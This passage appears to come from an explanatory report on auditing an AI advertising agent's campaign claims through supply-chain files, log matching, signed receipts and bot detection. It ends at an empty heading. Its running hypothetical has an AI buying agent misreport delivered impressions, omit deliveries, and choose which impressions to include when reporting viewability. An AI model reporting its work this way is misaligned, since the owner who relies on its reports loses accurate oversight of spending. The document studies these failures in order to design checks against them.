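Advertising already has several records that buyers' agents do not write. The oldest described here, ads.txt, dates from 2017. Before then, a fraudster could offer a slot on a worthless site and label it as a well-known newspaper's, and buyers had no list to check. With ads.txt, the newspaper posts a public text file on its site naming the firms allowed to sell its space and the accounts they use. IAB Tech Lab's *Supply Chain Transparency* (2020) explains that only someone who controls the site can post the file.

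Exchanges and selling platforms publish a matching file, sellers.json, which lists who holds each account and whether the holder is a publisher, an intermediary or both. But according to *Identifying sellers through Sellers.json*, Google leaves out the name and domain of any seller marked as confidential.

Both files describe standing relationships, so neither identifies the firms that handled a particular sale. The SupplyChain object, which is sent with the request for bids, lists those firms. Each firm that takes payment for the slot adds an entry with the domain of the advertising system and the seller's account there. The entry can also include a request identifier, according to Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object*. A flag marks the chain as complete if it runs back to the owner of the site, according to PPC Land. *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization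 in Programmatic Advertising* (2026) describes sellers.json as defining the largest possible network and the SupplyChain object as recording the path of one transaction.

Suppose the chair shop's agent wants a slot on a home-decoration site. The request shows that the site sold the slot through account 4711 at exchange A, which resold it through account 88 at exchange B. The buying platform can then make three checks:

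- The site's ads.txt lists both accounts.
- Exchange A's sellers.json names the site's owner as the holder of account 4711.
- Exchange B's sellers.json names exchange A as the holder of account 88.

If a check fails, the platform can decline to bid. Many checks have failed for reasons that could be either carelessness or fraud. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) found ads.txt files that cited accounts missing from the exchange's own list, confidential entries that hid the seller, and intermediaries with no sellers.json. Misinformation sites had more of the ads.txt errors that make validation fail, even after the researchers adjusted for site popularity. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) concluded that low adoption and lack of enforcement made the tools by themselves unsuitable for preventing fraud. Compliance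 may have improved since those studies.

Even if the files had no errors, they would not confirm the agent's report, because they show that a firm had permission to sell the ad space but don't record how many ads it delivered. An authorised seller can also sell impressions served only to bots.

The count has to come from impression-level logs, which have one row per impression. In the log feed that Microsoft offers customers of its advertising exchange, for example, each row starts with a unique auction identifier and the time of the event. If the buyer's log and the seller's log use the same identifier, software can pair their rows. Microsoft warns that it may remove some values to comply with data-sharing restrictions, so the log a customer receives may be incomplete.

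### How much the supply-chain studies could match

The best evidence on whether such matching works is a 2020 study by ISBA, a trade body for British advertisers, and the accounting firm PwC. PwC collected data on 267 million impressions that 15 advertisers bought from 12 publishers between January and March. Digiday's *‘Unknown delta’* reports that ISBA struggled for nine months to get the data from technology vendors, and that much of what arrived was unusable. PwC could match only 12% of the impressions, about 32 million, from advertiser to publisher. It could not account for 15% of the advertisers' money.

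ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* reports much better results. PwC matched 58% of impressions, and the unexplained share of spending fell to 3%. The work took nine months instead of 18. ISBA attributes the improvement to better access to data, more standardised formats and an audit toolkit launched in February 2022.

According to Mi3, critics say the study showed the best case and that up to 96% of all impressions could not be matched end to end. If the critics counted the same matched impressions against a larger total, the 58% applies to only about 7% of that total (4 / 0.58). ISBA itself did not expect the rest of the market to achieve the study's results.

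The study's result may not hold for the 42% of impressions that could not be matched. PwC's Sam Tomlinson told The Media Leader (*ISBA/PwC*) that the unmatched share gave "no immediate cause for concern", because definitive matches are still hard to obtain and he did not expect the unmatched impressions to be very different. He may be right, but the unmatched data cannot confirm it. If 3% of the money spent on matched impressions is unexplained and the share for unmatched impressions is 15%, as in 2020, the overall share is about 8% (0.58 × 3% + 0.42 × 15%, assuming equal prices).

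ANA used logs mainly to find out what the money bought. Its 2023 study, with 21 marketers and 12 supply-chain companies, covered $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions. Of each dollar that entered a buying platform, 29 cents went to transaction costs and 35 cents went to ads that were invalid, could not be seen or measured, or ran on sites made mainly to carry advertising, leaving 36 cents.

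| Study | Impressions matched | Money unaccounted for | Money reaching publishers | Money buying good impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISBA and PwC, 2020 | 12% | 15% | Baseline | — |
| ISBA and PwC, second study | 58% | 3% | 8 percentage points above baseline | — |
| ANA, 2023 | — | — | 71% | 36% |
| ANA, second quarter of 2026 | — | — | 72.8% | 45.1% |

In the ANA's studies, the share of spending that reached publishers after transaction costs rose by less than two points in three years, while the share that bought good impressions rose by nine. Lower fees can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement, though the participants changed between the studies. The ANA found a similar pattern among advertisers in early 2026. The worse-performing half lost more than twice as much of its spending to ads that could not be measured or seen.

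The labels on these figures need checking too. In a release on the third quarter of 2025, ANA (2025) announced that the share of spending "reaching publishers" had risen 11 points since 2023 to 47.1%. Subtracting 11 gives 36%, but in the 2023 study that was the share that bought good impressions, while publishers received 71%. In its full report for the same quarter of 2025, ANA put its main index of good impressions at 39%, so an advertiser comparing its own campaign with "the ANA figure" needs to know which figure it is using.

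### Reconciling the chair shop's campaign

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends settling four things before opening any logs: the rule that the agent's actions should meet, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict from the records. This prevents anyone from choosing a convenient definition of an impression after seeing the totals. The chair shop's owner might write: "Sellers delivered 10 million impressions of our ads this month. An impression counts if its identifier appears in both the seller's log and our ad server's log." An ad server stores the ad and sends it to each screen.

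The owner, or a verifier the owner has hired, can then reconcile the report in five steps:

1. Arrange access to the logs before the campaign begins, using accounts that the agent cannot control. Sellers may delete or refuse to share data later.
2. Collect the invoices, the ad-server log, the buying platform's log and the sellers' logs directly from the firms that hold them. The agent's copies are not a substitute.
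3. Match the rows by transaction identifier, in both directions. Going from the buying platform's log to the other logs finds purchases with no delivery. Going the other way finds deliveries that the agent left out of its report, such as ads on a site the owner had banned.
4. Find out why each remaining row has no match, and classify it.
5. Compare the matched total with the invoices and with the agent's report.

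Suppose the invoices come to $100,000 for 10 million impressions, as the agent reported, but only 9.2 million appear in both logs. The owner classifies the other 800,000 as follows.

| Explanation | Impressions | Billed at $10 CPM | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform won the auction, but no ad loaded | 300,000 | $3,000 | Not delivered |
| A seller billed the same identifiers twice | 250,000 | $2,500 | Not delivered |
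| An exchange removed the identifier | 150,000 | $1,500 | Undecided |
| No log contains the impression, and the logs for that period are complete | 100,000 | $1,000 | Not delivered |

The undecided rows matter because an ad may have run even if its record is missing. Zhao counts an absence against a claim only if the record that should contain the event is complete for the period. Here the exchange removed the identifiers, so the ads may well have run. Sellers delivered between 9.2 and 9.35 million impressions, and the shop paid an effective CPM of $10.70 to $10.87. Either way, the agent's claim of 10 million is false, and the owner has grounds to dispute $6,500 of the bill.

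The agent's total agrees with the invoices, so it probably copied the sellers' figure. If so, its report is false, but the agent did not inflate it. If the invoices had shown 9.2 million and the agent had still written 10 million, the owner would have had more reason to suspect the agent. The reported ROAS would be 4 in either case, because it is not calculated from impressions.

Zhao has not tested the method on real records, and its assumption that independent writers are accurate fits advertising badly. A seller is independent of the shop's agent, but it earns money for each impression it logs. Its log is strong evidence when it contains fewer impressions than the seller billed, and much weaker evidence when it contains the same number. The rule above therefore requires the shop's ad server to have a record as well.

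### Signed messages and append-only logs

Records from other parties are less useful if someone can change them later. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The seller keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. Changing 9.2 million to 10 million in the message would make the signature invalid.

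An append-only log helps detect changes to a series of messages. In a simple version, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short value that changes whenever the data changes. If someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Whoever keeps the log could still recalculate all the later hashes to hide the edit, so another party needs to hold a copy of a recent hash.

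Larger logs combine hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one hash represents the whole log. The keeper of a log of 10 million impressions can then prove that it contains a particular one by supplying at most 24 hashes, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up at most 768 bytes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. Public logs of this type already record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

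*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies both techniques to AI agents. When an agent calls an outside service, the service signs a receipt, encrypts it so only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public append-only log. The agent never holds the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. A service could put a false time on its own receipt, so when a key has been revoked, the owner relies on the time recorded in the log.

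In the chair shop's case, the buying agent calls a publisher's sales agent to ask how many ads it has delivered. Suppose the sales agent answers 9.2 million and signs a receipt containing a hash of that answer. If the buying agent then shows the owner an altered answer of 10 million, its hash will not match the one in the receipt. But if the sales agent itself falsely answers 10 million, the receipt will still be valid, because it proves only who gave the figure and when. That still helps the owner in a dispute, because the publisher cannot later deny having given the figure.

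Signatures also cannot show that a log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent placed three orders and logged them all. In the other, it also placed a fourth order that it never logged. The signed log is identical in both, so the log alone cannot show which one happened. *Hearsay* provides evidence from a test. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

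Receipts can go missing in a similar way. An agent that bypasses the participating services generates none. Figuera also notes that a log's operator could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist. Searching several independent logs, or downloading an entire log, reduces the risk of missing receipts that an operator leaves out.

The same caution applies to approvals. If the agent's own chat window logs that the owner approved a $20,000 order, the only evidence comes from the agent's software. It is better for the buying platform to record the approval, with the seller and the amount, before it accepts the order. Zhao would also let a person approve a defined batch of purchases at once, since someone who has to confirm every purchase may stop reading the requests.

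Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, Figuera's software created one in about 0.45 milliseconds and could verify 100,000 in roughly 32 seconds. But as of May 2026 no service had adopted the system, and Figuera acknowledges that services have no inherent incentive to do so. A seller gains little from giving its customers signed evidence of its mistakes unless large buyers insist on it.

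### What the Agent Registry establishes

A signature is only useful if the owner knows whose key made it. IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry deals with the related problem of identifying the company that runs an agent. The registry is part of the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), IAB Tech Lab's framework for AI agents. IAB Tech Lab head Anthony Katsur argued in MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab's Katsur 'Clears The Air' On Agentic Mission* that the industry "needs a neutral party providing agent transparency".

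A company registers an agent by giving its name, web domain and the address where other software can reach it. To prove that it controls the domain, the company places a code from the registry in the domain's settings. The registry also checks that the address responds, and it can verify an identifier from the industry's privacy-consent systems. In March 2026 the registry had ten entries, including Amazon's and PubMatic's, according to PPC Land (2026). PPC Land describes the privacy identifier as a condition of approval, but only PubMatic's entry had one, and it was optional on the registration form.

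The registry can therefore protect the chair shop from an impostor. If an agent claims to sell PubMatic's ad space, the owner can check whether the agent is linked to PubMatic's domain. The registry doesn't check campaign results, so a registered agent can still report 10 million impressions when it delivered 9.2 million. Companies can also list up to ten endorsements or certifications, which an owner should confirm with the issuers.

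Later parts of the framework deal more directly with transactions. The Desk (2026) reported in January that IAB Tech Lab planned new signals for measurement and transaction integrity. IAB Tech Lab (2026) promoted "pricing integrity" in its July release, AAMP 2.3. In September, IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced AAMP 3.0, which standardises the process from a buyer's request for proposals to the purchase. Shared formats should make it easier to match one company's records with another's, but they do not make the numbers in those records more accurate.

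### The auction transparency standards

The Media Rating Council's final standards, published on January 29, 2026, set out what firms that run ad auctions should disclose. The standards began as a project of the agency group Omnicom. Omnicom's Ben Hovaness complained in the council's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) that "buyers still can't typically see the rules of the game".

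The Media Rating Council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) include several requirements that would help the chair shop reconcile its report with other parties' records. Buying platforms must compare the accounts in ads.txt with those in sellers.json, check that each supply chain leads to the owner of the ad space, and tell buyers how often chains are missing or wrong. Auction operators must report how they set the price and what each buyer paid, normally within a day or two and in a machine-readable form. The standards recommend naming the data fields that let buyers match these reports with outside records.

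Sellers have to send the shared transaction identifier only if buying platforms adopt multi-bidding (submitting several bids for one impression), and buying platforms have to use multi-bidding only if sellers send the identifier. Read literally, neither side has to act first, so both can comply while the shop's logs remain impossible to match.

The standards require line-by-line reports only "where feasible" and otherwise permit samples or campaign totals. A representative sample is enough to estimate average prices, but it can be nearly useless for matching records. If the buying platform and the seller each release a random 10% of their rows, only about 1% of impressions will appear in both samples. Nine in ten rows in either sample would have no match even if the full logs agreed completely. The firms can avoid this by using the same rule to select rows, such as taking every row whose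 identifier ends in 7.

Taking part is voluntary, as with the council's other standards. A platform that runs auctions for publishers can qualify even if some publishers refuse to let it share their information. MediaPost's *An Industry Push For Ad Auction Transparency Standards* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Meta and Amazon joined the working group and Google declined. The council's list of participating organisations includes Meta but neither Amazon nor Google.

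### Platforms that hold the only log

The council estimates that the vast majority of auction spending goes through closed platforms, such as those for search, social media and online shops. If the chair shop spends its $100,000 on Meta, the reconciliation is much less useful, because no other firm has a log to compare.

The owner can check the agent's report by downloading the figures directly from Meta and seeing whether the agent copied them correctly and used the right dates. The shop's own web server also records visits. If Meta reports 40,000 clicks and the server recorded 30,000 visits, the owner can ask about the difference. Some people will have closed the page before it loaded, so the gap alone does not prove that clicks were false.

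Impressions are harder to verify because most people who see an ad never click on it. Suppose the platform's log contains 10 million impressions. The platform may have delivered all of them, or delivered only 9 million and counted some twice. The shop's records would look the same in both cases, so delivery remains undecided unless an auditor can examine the platform's systems.

The new standards would give the owner somewhat more information. A closed platform that follows them has to disclose the type of auction, the factors that decide who wins, and any minimum price, which must be the same for all buyers at any given time. These disclosures help the owner judge whether prices make sense, but all the evidence still comes from the platform.

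If a platform signed its figures every day and an outside party kept copies, the platform could not revise last month's results without being detected. But the signatures would not reveal a wrong formula, such as the one Facebook used for average watch time, because the figures would already be wrong when the platform signed them.

If the platform also runs the buying agent, as Amazon does, the log the owner downloads isn't an independent check on the agent's report, because the same company produced both.

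### Buyer and seller agents with the same operator

A campaign on the open web can have the same weakness if one company operates both the buying agent and the sales agent. The company controls both logs, so it could add the same invented impressions to each. Every row would then match, even if the two agents have separate names and keys.

A match between two logs is stronger evidence when a false entry in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Suppose the seller's log contains 98% of real impressions and 2% of any that the buyer's side invents. A match then multiplies the odds that the impression was real by 49 (98 / 2). If the same operator runs both logs and copies every invented impression into each, false impressions will match at least as often as real ones, and a match will give the owner almost no evidence that an impression was real. A match rate close to 100% may just mean that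 both logs came from one database.

Figuera acknowledges that signed receipts have the same problem if a service colludes with the agent's operator, and suggests looking for receipts from other services involved in the same transaction. The owner can similarly require a record from a firm the operator does not control, such as the publisher's own ad server or an ad server that the shop itself pays for. If the operator is also the publisher, only the shop's ad server or an outside verifier meets this requirement.

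The shop's owner first has to find out whether the two agents have the same operator. The registry can help when both entries list the same domain, but a company can register agents under the domains of different subsidiaries, and the form doesn't require a legal name. The shop should ask its agency to state in the contract which companies operate the agents on each side and whether any of them share an owner.

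## Valid exposure: bots, fraud and ads nobody could see

The chair shop's owner matched logs and established that sellers delivered at least 9.2 million of the 10 million impressions in the agent's report. The agent's second claim is that real people had a chance to see those ads. An impression supports that claim only if the ad was served to a person rather than a bot and stayed on the screen long enough for the person to notice it.

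The industry calls the second property viewability. Under the usual thresholds of the Media Rating Council (MRC), a display ad is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second, though 30% is enough for very large ads. A video ad needs half of its pixels on screen for two continuous seconds. These thresholds are low, and an ad that meets them may still go unnoticed. The *IAB and MRC Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) treat attention as separate from delivery.

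A high viewability rate is no evidence that the audience was human, because a bot can keep an ad on the screen for a full minute without anyone seeing it. An ad at the foot of a page, meanwhile, is not viewable if a human reader never scrolls down to it.

### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

Invalid traffic consists of impressions or clicks that should not count. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides it by how hard it is to find. General invalid traffic is whatever a service can identify with lists and standard checks, such as search-engine crawlers, visits from data centres known for bots, and pages that a browser loads in advance but the user never opens. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes bots that pose as people, takes deeper analysis and often human investigators to detect.

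Neither category requires bad intent. An ad shown to a crawler that archives web pages is wasted, even though the crawler's operator isn't cheating anyone. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the council avoids the word "fraud" for this reason.

Every accredited digital service must remove general invalid traffic from its counts, but removing sophisticated invalid traffic is optional. An accredited impression count may therefore include bots built to imitate people. If the shop's agent cites such a count, the owner should ask whether the service also filters sophisticated invalid traffic.

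### How detectors find bots

The simplest way to detect bots is to compare visitors with published lists. When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user agent, which names the browser and device. Many crawlers identify themselves in the user agent, and IAB Tech Lab keeps a list of the names they use. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that works against ad fraud, keeps a list of data-centre IP addresses. Lists are cheap to use and rarely misidentify a bot that gives its real name, but they miss any bot that gives a false name and uses an unlisted address.

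Other detectors look for inconsistent device and network signals, such as those from a program imitating a phone. These signals become outdated. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* describes an ad for the chocolate maker Hershey's that went to a bot in an Australian data centre. The platforms apparently placed the bot in Wilmington, Delaware, because its network address had belonged to a US location nearly three years earlier.

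A third method looks for statistical anomalies across many visits. Suppose 500 devices each load the chair ad exactly 40 times a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. People could not produce that pattern, even though any single visit could be a person's. Somebody has to decide how odd a pattern must be before the detector flags it, and a stricter setting catches more bots but also flags more people. Checking for data-centre addresses can also flag real people, because those who use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location appear to be in a data centre.

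### What a detector's mistakes do to the count

Suppose 5% of the shop's 9.2 million impressions are invalid. The verifier's detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the valid ones.

| | Invalid | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 368,000 | 87,400 | 455,400 |
| Not flagged | 92,000 | 8,652,600 | 8,744,600 |
| Total | 460,000 | 8,740,000 | 9,200,000 |

The detector misses 92,000 bot impressions, and 19% of its flags are wrong (87,400 / 455,400). It flags only 1% of valid impressions by mistake, but that produces many wrong flags because valid impressions outnumber invalid ones by 19 to 1. If only 1% of the impressions were invalid, 55% of the flags would be wrong.

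With perfect detection, 8.74 million valid impressions would remain, and the $100,000 would have bought them at an effective CPM of $11.44. The imperfect detector leaves 8.7446 million, which gives the same CPM to the cent. It misjudges 179,400 impressions, but its two kinds of mistake happen to almost cancel out. The total is accurate enough for calculating a price but less fair as a basis for refunds, because $874 of the $4,554 that the shop could claim at a $10 CPM would be for ads that did reach people.

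If *v* is the true invalid share, *s* the share of invalid impressions the detector catches and *e* the share of valid ones it flags, then the flagged share is

*r* = *sv* + *e*(1 − *v*),

and so *v* = (*r* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*). The owner could use this to correct the verifier's figure, but only by knowing *s* and *e*. Estimating them takes a set of visits whose true nature somebody already knows, and for bots built to escape notice no complete set exists. The Media Rating Council writes that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

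Counting only viewable impressions reduces the total further, and the agent can choose which impressions to include when it calculates the viewability rate. Suppose software could measure viewability for 90% of the 8.74 million valid impressions, and 70% of the measured impressions were viewable. The agent can truthfully report a viewability rate of 70%, but the owner knows of only 5.5 million viewable impressions, or 63% of the valid ones. The shop paid $18.16 per thousand for these.

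### Methbot and 3ve

In November 2018 US prosecutors unsealed a 13-count indictment against eight people from Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan over two large ad fraud schemes. The Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* puts the losses in the tens of millions of dollars. A jury convicted one of the defendants, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison.

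The group behind Methbot, a scheme that ran from September 2014 to December 2016, rented computers in commercial data centres. Prosecutors said 1,900 servers loaded ads on more than 5,000 fabricated websites, CyberScoop reports. The audience was also fake, but the advertisers' delivery records would have shown ads loading on pages as usual.

The other scheme, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), used malware to take over household and business computers, so a list of data centres would not have caught visits from them. The Department of Justice counts more than 1.7 million infected computers in the whole scheme. MarTech's *Feds take down international hacker ring that cost advertisers millions* reports that White Ops, a bot-detection company now called HUMAN Security, put the number at 1.7 million or more at any given time. White Ops' figure implies a larger total, since infected machines come and go.

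White Ops also estimated that 3ve counterfeited more than 10,000 websites and sent 3 to 12 billion requests a day offering ad space for sale. If 3 billion requests had each led to a paid impression at a $10 CPM, advertisers would have paid $30 million in one day, about as much as the losses prosecutors described for the two schemes over several years. Either very few of the requests led to a paid ad, or the true losses were far larger than prosecutors could document. The US later recovered over $15 million from Swiss bank accounts.

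The operators of 3ve checked whether security companies had flagged particular computers as fraudulent. A detector that works well this month may work badly next month because fraudsters study it.

### Filtering before the bid and removing impressions afterwards

A buying platform can filter bots before it bids. It looks up the visitor in a verifier's database and can decline to bid if the visitor is a known bot, so the shop pays nothing. The platform decides whether to follow the verifier's advice. Bots can also be removed after the ad is delivered. Code inside the ad records the visitor's IP address and user agent, and the verifier subtracts invalid impressions from its count. The shop then has to get its money back.

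The Media Rating Council requires invalid traffic to be removed after delivery but does not require filtering before the bid. It advises caution about such filtering because fraudsters can infer from a refusal to bid that their bot has been detected, then vary it until the bids return. Filtering also hides the worst sites from the final report, since their bots are never counted.

The council concedes that this risk is smaller for bots that declare themselves. Their names are already on industry lists, which any platform can subscribe to and use without a verifier's help. An advertiser seems to gain nothing when a platform shows ads to such bots anyway.

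Removing invalid impressions after delivery may also be too late for a buying agent. Suppose real visitors click on 1% of the shop's ads everywhere, but on one site 10% of impressions go to bots that click on 20% of the ads they load. That site's click rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, so an agent that optimizes for clicks will move money there within days. A refund at the end of the month does not undo those decisions, so the agent needs the verifier's corrected figures while the campaign is running.

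### Adalytics' test with known bots

Most bot detection starts with ad traffic and tries to pick out the bots. For *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, the research firm Adalytics instead obtained records of web visits that it knew bots had made, and looked for ads in them.

The records came from three crawlers with harmless purposes such as research and security: HTTP Archive, URLScan.io and one whose owner Adalytics did not name. The records covered more than two million websites and more than seven years. Every ad in them had been served to a bot. Adalytics then searched the ads' source code for traces of the companies that had bought, sold or checked them.

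Adalytics found that bots had been served ads from thousands of brands. Some of the ads went to HTTP Archive's bot, which identifies itself as a bot and has been on the industry's bot list since 2013. US Navy ads reached declared bots in Google's data centres, even though the ads' code referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. The Trade Desk, which runs a large ad-buying platform, served bots ads for its own services. Adalytics also examined a tool that the verification firm IAS sells to publishers. In the sample, the tool labelled declared bots as valid human traffic 17% of the time and undeclared bots 77% of the time.

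Adalytics also wrote that clients' logs and invoices "suggested that advertisers were billed" for ads served to declared bots, and this finding caused most of the trouble.

The method provides strong evidence that ads reached these bots, because the visitors' identities were known. It cannot show what share of all advertising goes to bots, since Adalytics looked only at bot visits. A trace of a verifier in an ad's code also doesn't prove that the advertiser had switched on filtering before the bid, or that the verifier failed to recognise the bot. Adalytics acknowledged much of this in its caveats and warned readers not to assume that a company that handled such an ad was at fault.

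AdExchanger asked more than a dozen people in the industry how declared bots could have got through. Several pointed to missing data. The selling platform does not have to include the user agent in its request for bids, and one source said The Trade Desk's software could not use the user agent to exclude an impression in real time. Yet The Trade Desk described IAS's filter on its own screens as working at the user-agent level. A former IAS employee recalled seeing the company run detection on only half of its traffic. The Media Rating Council says that none of the services it accredits for detecting invalid traffic uses sampling. Both statements could be true if the employee was describing an unaudited product or an earlier period. One specialist in bot detection rejected the explanations offered and called the problem a "detection failure", because it had lasted more than three years.

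### DoubleVerify's reply and the council's criticism

DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had confused filtering with detection. If a declared bot gets past the filter, the company detects it after delivery and removes the impression from the billable count it gives the advertiser. It said it had correctly identified the bot in every example it received before publication. It also objected that URLScan.io's crawler does not declare itself by default. URLScan.io's chief executive confirmed this, saying that doing so "would defeat the purpose of the tool".

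The company said declared bots account for less than 0.03% of impressions when its filter is on. On the chair shop's 9.2 million impressions, that would be at most 2,760, worth about $28. If the figure is right, declared bots cost a small advertiser almost nothing and matter mainly as a test of whether the filters work. However, the company has given different figures for the filter's performance. In its reply, it claimed a reduction of 75–98% depending on the client's settings, and in its later lawsuit it claimed that the filter stops 99%.

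DoubleVerify says it reviewed all 115 cases cited in the report and had detected every "eligible" impression, according to MediaNews4U. In its lawsuit, the company says at least 62 of the 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to it. If "eligible" means impressions that DoubleVerify was in a position to check, its claim of full detection covers at most 53 cases.

DoubleVerify did worse in a publisher's test, missing 21% of documented bot visits, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the company quotes and disputes. DoubleVerify replied that the test used undeclared bots, that catching about 80% of those was a good result, and that it might have caught the rest after delivery. That may be so, but an advertiser who had read only about the 99% figure might be surprised by the lower rate.

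The two sides may both be right about billing. DoubleVerify can subtract an impression from its count, but the buying platform sends the invoice, and the advertiser has to reconcile that invoice with DoubleVerify's count. Buyers told the Journal that they rarely ask for refunds because verifiers report so few bots. An advertiser could therefore pay for an impression that DoubleVerify had correctly removed. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing the platforms' invoices and refunds for the same impressions.

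In April 2025 the Media Rating Council criticised Adalytics' report for not mentioning the requirement to remove bots after delivery. It said readers might wrongly conclude that an accredited filter had failed whenever an ad reached a bot, when the buying and selling platforms decide whether to serve the ad. It pointed out that Adalytics competes with some of the companies it writes about and has no accreditation, so nobody has audited its methods. The council also had an interest, since the report cast doubt on services it had accredited.

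The council's statement also supports DoubleVerify and IAS less than it first seems to. The council had not tested each of Adalytics' examples. It had never accredited IAS's pre-bid filter, DoubleVerify's Scibids bidding software or either company's publisher tools. It does not see billing, so it could not confirm that advertisers had avoided paying for the bots. It could say only that its annual audits test whether accredited services apply the bot lists to the impressions they report.

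### The ruling of April 2026

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025. On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland let most of the case proceed, including claims of false advertising and defamation by implication, in which true statements together suggest something false. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, Chuang found it plausible that Adalytics's report implied that DoubleVerify's filter was ineffective and that customers paid for the bots as a result. He dismissed a claim of interference with business relationships but allowed DoubleVerify to refile it.

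Tushnet's *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), a legal blog post, notes some doubts from the judge, who thought the report read more like an analysis than an advertisement. He also observed that DoubleVerify had not alleged that any material number of its customers leave the filter off, which weakens the argument that the bots reached only customers with the filter off. The report's general disclaimers did not protect Adalytics at this stage because none specifically denied the damaging implication.

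A court must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true when it decides whether a case may continue. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the implication was false, whether any customer paid for bots or how well DoubleVerify's filter works. It also left open whether Adalytics published the report to promote its own products, which DoubleVerify must show to win on false advertising. For an advertiser choosing a verifier, the ruling is not evidence for or against either company's technology.

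### When the visitor is a shopper's AI assistant

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to find an office chair for under $250. The assistant opens 40 web pages with three ads on each and recommends two chairs. No person saw those 120 ads, but the assistant made every visit for a real customer.

Such visits often happen close to a purchase. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 85% of requests from AI agents in HUMAN Security's data for October 2026 went to product and search pages. This figure is a share of agent traffic, so it does not show what share of a site's whole audience is assistants.

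The council's existing definitions can support either answer. The council classes bots and crawlers as invalid, which seems to include an assistant that declares itself. But Media Rating Council (2024) exempts "virtual machine legitimate browsing" from its rule on data-centre traffic, and an assistant that runs a browser in the cloud for a real user could arguably qualify for this exemption.

An opinion column in AdExchanger argues for a new category of traffic, on the grounds that blocking all non-human activity is too blunt and that "invalid traffic" is the wrong term for trusted agents acting on behalf of real people. This is persuasive about access, since a shop that blocks assistants will lose customers who use them. It is much less persuasive about counting impressions, because advertisers who pay by CPM are paying for chances to influence people. The shopper might have opened five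 pages herself and loaded 15 ads. If the 120 ads her assistant loaded are counted instead, the campaign appears eight times as large without reaching any more people. Fraudsters could also pass off their bots as shopping assistants.

The answer changes if the shopper sees the ad, either because she watches the assistant work in her own browser or because its reply includes a sponsored listing for a chair. These are human exposures, and the usual tests of time on screen could apply to them with some adaptation. The sensible course is to report the assistants' other visits on a separate line and leave them out of the impressions billed at the human rate. The shop's owner can write this into the contract now.

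The industry has no agreed rule yet. In July 2026, the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) listed "human-involved" exposure of AI agents among the grey areas of invalid traffic that its new standards needed to address. At the time, the council expected to finish those standards in phases through 2026 and early 2027. In November, it moved the first public draft to the first quarter of 2027 and the second to the middle of that year, according to Rijo's *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (2026). Topics for the standards include invalid traffic and the measurement of ads inside conversations with language models.

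IAB Tech Lab published guidance on crawlers and bots in May 2026. It is meant to help publishers decide what access to give non-human visitors, according to MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules*. Whether an advertiser should pay for those visitors is a separate question. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July would require AI crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to the sites they visit. If it passed, detectors could recognise more assistants from a list.

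The IAB released its AI-Era Attribution Blueprint on November 12, 2026. *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026) describes the blueprint's three categories of sale: Human-Owned, AI-Assisted and AI-Executed. The category depends on how far the AI, rather than the shopper, created the interest, chose the product and completed the purchase. The blueprint defines who may claim a part in a sale and what evidence they need, but it doesn't assign percentages of credit. *Paid Search Has An AI Blind Spot* (Jarboe, 2026) sums up the principle as "A Claim Is Not Credit".

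The blueprint's categories apply to sales, so counting a purchase as AI-Assisted does not make the 120 page ads valid impressions. The categories address a gap in the records, because in data the IAB cites, only 8.8% of visits that follow an AI's mention of a brand come directly from the AI. Many of the others are recorded as search or direct visits, and an agent that reads only the shop's web statistics will credit them to the wrong source.

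AI platforms hold much of the evidence the blueprint calls for and do not yet disclose it. Digiday warned in August that independent measurement might come to depend on data from the companies that sell the advertising. The October figures illustrate this concern, because Meta and OpenAI, which both sell ads, together sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded.

### Comparing the verifier's count with the agent's report

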